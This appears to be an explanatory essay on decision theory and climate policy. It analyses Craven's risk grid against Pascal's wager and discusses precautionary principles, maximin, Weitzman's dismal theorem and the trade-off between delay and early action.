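Craven's revised argument doesn't directly address rival catastrophes, although his enlarged grid allows for policies that make things worse. His way of judging evidence could also be applied to those catastrophes, by checking whether any credible organisations expect emissions cuts to lead to nuclear war.

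### How the two arguments compare

Pascal's wager offers an infinite prize, but the losses in Craven's grid are finite. Connolley and Mises Daily both treat the loss in the lower right cell as nearly infinite, and Mises Daily describes it as the end of human life on earth. The disasters Craven put there would be terrible, but many people could survive them. Rendall argues that even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, and that probabilities therefore still matter.

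The arguments also differ in how much evidence there is to use. Pascal thought that reason could decide nothing about God, whereas scientists can measure and model the climate. Craven set the evidence aside anyway in his 2007 video, which made his argument more Pascalian than it had to be. Others have since done the same. Tidman (2022), in *Pascal's Climate Wager*, writes that nobody needs to prove or disprove anything before acting, and counts this as an advantage. But he also assumes that acting would be worthwhile even if humans weren't causing the change, because renewable energy would be good anyway. That assumption makes action dominate, so he hardly needs a wager, but he would need the evidence if he dropped it.

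Craven's argument has a clear advantage over Pascal's because it doesn't require belief. Pascal wanted people to become believers, and since they can't do that at will, he advised them to take holy water and attend masses until faith followed. Critics have objected that this corrupts a person's judgement, and that God might not reward people who believe out of self-interest. Craven's viewers can choose column A while thinking that global warming is probably false, just as people insure a house that they don't expect to burn down. Their motives don't matter either, because avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions has the same effect even if a sceptic does it grudgingly.

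Rival hypotheses are a problem for both arguments, but a bigger one for Pascal's wager than for Craven's grid. It is hard to see what would count as evidence that Odin is more likely to exist than Cargile's number-loving gods. Economists and historians can at least study whether energy taxes cause depressions and whether depressions cause wars. Their estimates may be poor, but they would be good enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 30% one.

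### When the loss is unlimited

A finite loss can still produce a Pascalian argument if it is large enough. The break-even probability, C/(rL), falls towards zero as L grows without limit, provided the cost and effectiveness of action stay the same. Any probability above zero, however small, therefore justifies acting if the loss is large enough. If action costs 25 and is fully effective, someone who puts the threat at 5% should act if the loss is more than 500, and someone who puts it at one in a billion should act if the loss is more than 25 billion.

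Hájek and Jackson use this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* to repair Pascal's wager without an infinite reward. Pascal has only a finite number of readers, so there is a smallest nonzero probability that any of them gives to God's existence. A finite reward large enough to persuade a reader with that probability will also persuade everyone with a higher one.

The same reasoning can make people easy to exploit. Hájek and Jackson retell a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can deliver, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. Since the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, he hands it over. Some philosophers would treat such tiny probabilities as zero. Others reply that anyone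 who does this can be led through a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The dispute is unsettled, which is a good reason not to base climate policy on a tiny probability if a larger one is available.

Rival catastrophes matter more as the stakes rise. The table below assumes that action costs 25 and is fully effective, first with no rival catastrophe and then with a 1% chance that acting causes an equally large disaster.

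| Loss if the threat is real and nobody acts | Break-even probability, no rival | Break-even probability, 1% rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 1.0025% |

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero if there is no rival, but never below 1% with the rival included. When there is any rival and the stakes are enormous, the cost of acting hardly matters, and the choice depends almost entirely on whether acting prevents more risk of disaster than it creates. The probabilities therefore still have to be compared, however large L is.

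If a loss were literally infinite, expected value would give no guidance. Rendall imagines an American government that burns as much fossil fuel as it can. This policy might provoke voters into electing a Green government, or benevolent aliens into stepping in. If saving the planet has infinite value, any chance of these outcomes gives burning the fuel an infinite expected value too. Pascal's argument has the same defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who ignore the wager and go for a hamburger may still end up believing in God, so going for a hamburger also has an infinite expected value.

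The grid is therefore a Pascal's wager if it leaves out p or treats L as unlimited, and ordinary risk management if someone estimates both. The 2007 video left out p. Craven's book includes it, but a reader who imagines an unlimited disaster in the lower right cell can still choose column A at almost any probability, even if they know little about the climate.

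## When worst-case reasoning justifies precaution

People who reason as Craven did often appeal to the precautionary principle, but that name covers rules of very different strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the weaker one, from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under that version, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to carry on the risky activity bears the burden of proof.

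The Rio version supports Craven's point that uncertainty is no excuse for waiting, but it isn't enough to decide between the columns. Someone still has to show that a measure is cost-effective, which takes some idea of C, r and L. The Wingspread version comes closer to requiring column A. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions paralyse people, because regulating and not regulating both carry some risk, so the principle forbids both. Defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers on the two sides are rarely equal. This reply answers the charge of paralysis, but it requires people to compare the dangers before applying the principle.

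In May 2010 the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking*, attacked the whole style of reasoning. He described it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. That is an accurate description of maximin on Craven's grid. Schneier gave four reasons against it:

- It looks at only half of the costs and benefits.
- It expects people to prove that a nightmare is impossible.
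- It can support either side of a question. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without one the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.
- It rewards ignorance, because imagination fills in whatever the evidence leaves blank.

Craven partly escapes the first complaint because he assigned a high cost to acting, but the others apply to his 2007 video. Schneier also wanted anyone who proposes a change to justify it. That rule is of limited help with climate policy because a carbon tax changes the economy while carbon emissions change the atmosphere, so each side can say the other is proposing the change.

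A commenter on Schneier's post replied that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events. The commenter thought that inventing one can be worse than admitting ignorance, and gave the example of the formulas banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis. If the commenter is right, expected value can't be calculated reliably for such events, and maximin may still be useful.

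### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say when. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles for a just society. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin is reasonable if:

- people cannot know the probabilities, or can know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them;
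- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thought that climate change meets the conditions. In an earlier essay, Gardiner (2004) argued that the probability of significant damage from gradual warming is either high or unknown, and that the probabilities of abrupt changes are unknown. Craven's grid meets the condition about probabilities only if its bottom row stands for catastrophe, because scientists could say a good deal about the odds of some warming. Even a rough range can make maximin unnecessary. If the break-even probability is 5% and everyone agrees that p lies between 10% and 60%, expected value already favours acting.

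The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder for the original grid to meet. By choosing column A, people give up the chance to avoid a cost that Craven made as large as a global depression, and nearly everyone cares about avoiding a depression. His concession to the sceptics therefore weakens the case for using maximin. Gardiner relied on a much smaller cost, about 2% of world output. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who had calculated in 1997 that a permanent loss of 2% would delay a doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062. Craven's book fits Gardiner's condition better than the video does because it no longer assumes that acting would cause exceptional economic damage.

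Column B clearly contains an unacceptable outcome. But the worst outcome in column A must also be acceptable, or the minimum that maximin guarantees isn't worth having. In the first worked example, where action prevented only 40% of the damage, people who acted could still lose 85 out of 100.

An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows why it matters whether a precaution works. Adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it, be unnecessary, or fail, and the chemical also harms animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, the worst result is a loss of 17 with treatment and 12 without it. Leaving the lake alone is therefore the maximin choice, but treating it is the minimax regret choice, because the largest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it.

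Craven's grid has no row for the case where the threat is real but action achieves nothing. If that row is added, the worst result of acting is the full disaster plus the wasted cost, so maximin switches to column B, however unlikely failure is. Adding a rival catastrophe has the same effect. Anyone who uses maximin to argue for climate policy has to rule out the failure row as unrealistic.

In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue that Rawls imagined a choice between two well-defined options, whereas nobody knows in enough detail what a working decarbonised energy system for the whole world would look like, or how to build it in time. Strict policies might also bring to power a government that abandons them, or drive polluting industries abroad. These are good reasons not to treat column A as safe, but they don't make column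 B any safer, and people can start decarbonising without a complete plan.

Requiring threats to be realistic rules out monsters and giant hamsters. According to the philosopher Hopster, this requirement is the one point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree. Craven's credibility spectrum could be used to test whether a threat is realistic, but any such test reintroduces likelihood in a crude form. It gives a threat that barely passes the same weight as a certainty and ignores one that barely fails. If nuclear war caused by emissions cuts passed the test, maximin could again favour doing nothing.

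Some philosophers defend maximin on grounds of justice as well as ignorance. Catriona McKinnon compares two worst cases, "Unnecessary Expenditure" and "Methane Nightmare", which closely match the upper left and lower right cells of Craven's grid. She argues that justice requires making the worst-off people as well off as possible, including those in future generations, and that this favours paying for the precaution. Her argument explains why one might refuse to gamble even at good odds, since the people who save money by doing nothing are mostly not the ones who would suffer the nightmare. It will persuade only those who accept that view of justice, and it supports a precaution only if the precaution works.

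Gardiner presented his rule as the core of the precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* disputes this, citing several precautionary practices in navigation that no single formula captures. That may be so, but a rule can still be right for some cases.

Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, objects instead that the rule is unnecessary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he compares it with treating outcomes as equally probable when there is no information about them, then maximising expected value. He finds that this method gives the same answers wherever Gardiner's conditions hold and also works elsewhere. On Craven's grid, equal probabilities favour acting whenever the break-even probability is below 50%. If acting is cheap and effective enough to satisfy Gardiner's conditions, the break-even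 probability will usually be far lower, so Bognar seems right about the two-row case.

The reply draws on what Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, which is to treat the world as if it were a casino with known odds. Bognar's rule of equal odds also has a serious weakness, because the probabilities depend on how many rows the grid has. Catastrophe gets a probability of 50% in a grid with two rows, but 20% if someone adds rows for mild, moderate and severe warming, although nobody has learned anything about the climate. Adding intermediate rows doesn't affect maximin, but adding a single row for failure can reverse what it recommends, so people using either rule still have to think about which rows belong in the grid.

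### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman kept the probabilities and reached a conclusion that sounds like maximin. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called his result the dismal theorem. In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

1. Past observations tell people a lot about ordinary outcomes and very little about extreme ones, which have rarely or never happened.
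2. People therefore don't know how widely outcomes can vary. Allowing for this gives the probability curve a "fat tail", which means that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.
3. The harm from losing more rises quickly, because people close to starvation need their remaining income far more than rich people do.
4. If the harm rises faster than the probability falls, each more extreme outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before it, and the total has no finite limit.

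The invented figures below show how the last step works. Each disaster is ten times as bad as the one above it. In the first case the probability falls by a factor of 20 each time, and in the second by a factor of only 5.

| Loss | Probability, fast fall | Adds to expected loss | Probability, slow fall | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 2% | 20 |
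| 10,000 | 0.025% | 2.5 | 0.4% | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.00125% | 1.25 | 0.08% | 80 |

The first total never exceeds 20, however far the table continues. The second grows without limit, and almost all of it comes from the worst and least likely disasters.

Weitzman put a limit on the loss and didn't claim that society should pay an infinite amount. The limit depends on how much society would pay to slightly reduce the risk of its own destruction, and the theorem describes what happens as that valuation grows. In one of his examples, society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption and would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. With a valuation of 100 times consumption, roughly what studies suggest for an individual life, his formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which valuation is right, so the calculation depends heavily on a number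 that is close to a guess.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, also argued that climate change is a real case of this kind. He noted that carbon dioxide had stayed roughly between 180 and 280 parts per million over 800,000 years and had since reached 385. Using 22 studies cited by the UN's climate panel in 2007 and a rough allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, he estimated a chance of about 5% that eventual warming would exceed 10°C and about 1% that it would exceed 20°C. These estimates reflect the evidence of the time and are not current.

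The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he showed that a fat tail alone isn't enough to produce its result. By his definition, both cases in the table have fat tails, but only one has an unlimited total. The result depends on how fat the tail is and how strongly people dislike risk.

To measure real tails, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of his country-years. Even so, his estimates of the tail implied that the theorem would apply only if people were much more averse to risk than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about wars and revolutions, but it can't settle Weitzman's question. A country in ruins can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. That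 would be impossible if the whole world were in ruins, and Weitzman's point was that history contains no such case.

Nordhaus also thought that ice-core records rule out warming of more than about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which would make the expected loss finite. Weitzman answered that such a limit only replaces infinity with a very large number, whose size depends on the limit chosen. He seems right, since 12°C would be a catastrophe too. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared less about the mathematics than about the basic ideas. The criticism does not refute the basic idea that people cannot ignore extreme outcomes just because they are improbable, and Nordhaus agreed that tail events sometimes matter enormously.

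Nordhaus's most useful objection for Craven's grid is that the theorem contains no policies. It describes the expected loss in column B but not how much of that loss column A would prevent. Nordhaus pointed out that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the chance of one should not affect what people do. The same is true of any part of the climate's fat tail that emissions cuts can't remove.

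Bergkamp's *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe*, a 2016 guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's site, called the theorem a mathematical version of Pascal's wager. He thought two differences made the theorem worse than the wager. First, believing in God is a private decision that costs society almost nothing, while preventing a climate catastrophe takes enormous public spending. Second, people can gather evidence about the climate, so he argued that they should do that first instead of acting on faith.

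The comparison is fair in the limiting case, where almost any sum would be worth paying. But Pascal's conclusion holds for any probability above zero, while Weitzman's depends on how quickly the probabilities fall, which is partly a scientific question. This difference also helps answer the complaint, which Bergkamp takes from the economists Gary Yohe and Richard Tol, that the theorem would apply to every conceivable disaster and leave no way to set priorities. Weitzman thought each disaster had to be judged separately. Astronomers know enough about asteroids to estimate the chance of a very large impact within two centuries, which he put at about one in 500,000, thousands of times smaller than the climate risk he feared.

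### Waiting to learn

Craven's grid treats the choice as if people made it once. Yohe and Tol, as Bergkamp reports, preferred to invest in understanding how catastrophes might happen and to correct policy along the way. The earlier example of waiting as a third column has a general form. With d for the share of the loss that delay makes unavoidable, and assuming that people learn the truth in time and that action otherwise works perfectly, waiting is better than acting now when

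(1 − p)C > pdL.

If delay does no harm (d = 0), waiting is the better choice unless the threat is certain. In the earlier example, where delay made 40% of the damage unavoidable, waiting is better only when p is below about 38%. If there is also only a 50% chance that people learn the truth in time, and they otherwise never act, the threshold falls to about 30%.

Weitzman saw irreversible commitments in both acting and waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but money spent on clean technology is also hard to recover if it proves unnecessary. Climate change develops slowly enough to allow some learning, but the climate also responds over centuries, so people may learn the truth too late to use it. The philosopher Henry Shue takes a harder line, warning that unambitious climate policy "might be the last gamble possible", as quoted by Steigleder and colleagues.

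Infrastructure makes the consequences of delay worse than they look. Gardiner cites an estimate that by the end of 2000 the United States had built about four-fifths of the generating capacity it would use in 2010. A country that waits will usually keep building power stations, and it must then either scrap them early or live with their emissions.

Small early steps can be better than either column of Craven's grid. Suppose that spending 5 now on research and the cheapest emissions cuts would reduce the damage locked in by delay from 40 to 10, and that people would spend the other 20 only if the threat proved real. The total loss would be 5 if the threat is false and 35 if it is real. With these numbers, the staged policy beats both waiting and full action whenever p is between about 14% and 67%. Gardiner recommends a similar start, with energy savings that pay for themselves and other low-cost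 measures.

### Real costs and damages

The UN climate panel estimated in 2022 that limiting warming to 2°C would cost between 1.3% and 2.7% of world output in 2050, not counting any damage avoided. Estimates of the damage vary much more. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published one of the best known in Nature in 2024. They calculated that climate change would reduce world income by 19% by mid-century whatever happened to emissions, and by about 62% in 2100 if emissions were high. Other researchers found that faulty economic data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results, and that the figure for 2100 fell to 23% without that country. Nature retracted the paper in December 2025. The team's revised estimate for mid-century was 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty.

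The mid-century figure can't serve as L in the break-even formula, because r is zero for damage that happens whatever people do about emissions. The 23% figure allows a rough estimate, although it comes from a correction to a retracted analysis and refers to a later date than the costs. If action prevented half of a 23% loss, the break-even probability would be between 11% and 23%. If unchecked warming halved world output, an assumed severe case, and action again prevented half the loss, the break-even probability would be between 5% and 11%. In both cases p is the probability of damage on that scale, not of warming itself.

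These figures also apply only if the whole world acts. Suppose a country produces 2% of the world's emissions and would suffer the same 23% loss as everyone else. If it joined in, it might pay 2.7% of its output and prevent only about 0.2% of its output in damage to itself. Acting would not be worth the cost to that country even if the threat were certain, unless its example persuaded others to follow. A similar distinction came up in 2026 in arguments about the risk of an AI disaster. A 10% chance of disaster is an ordinary probability, but the chance that one person's work prevents it may be tiny, and that chance belongs in r.
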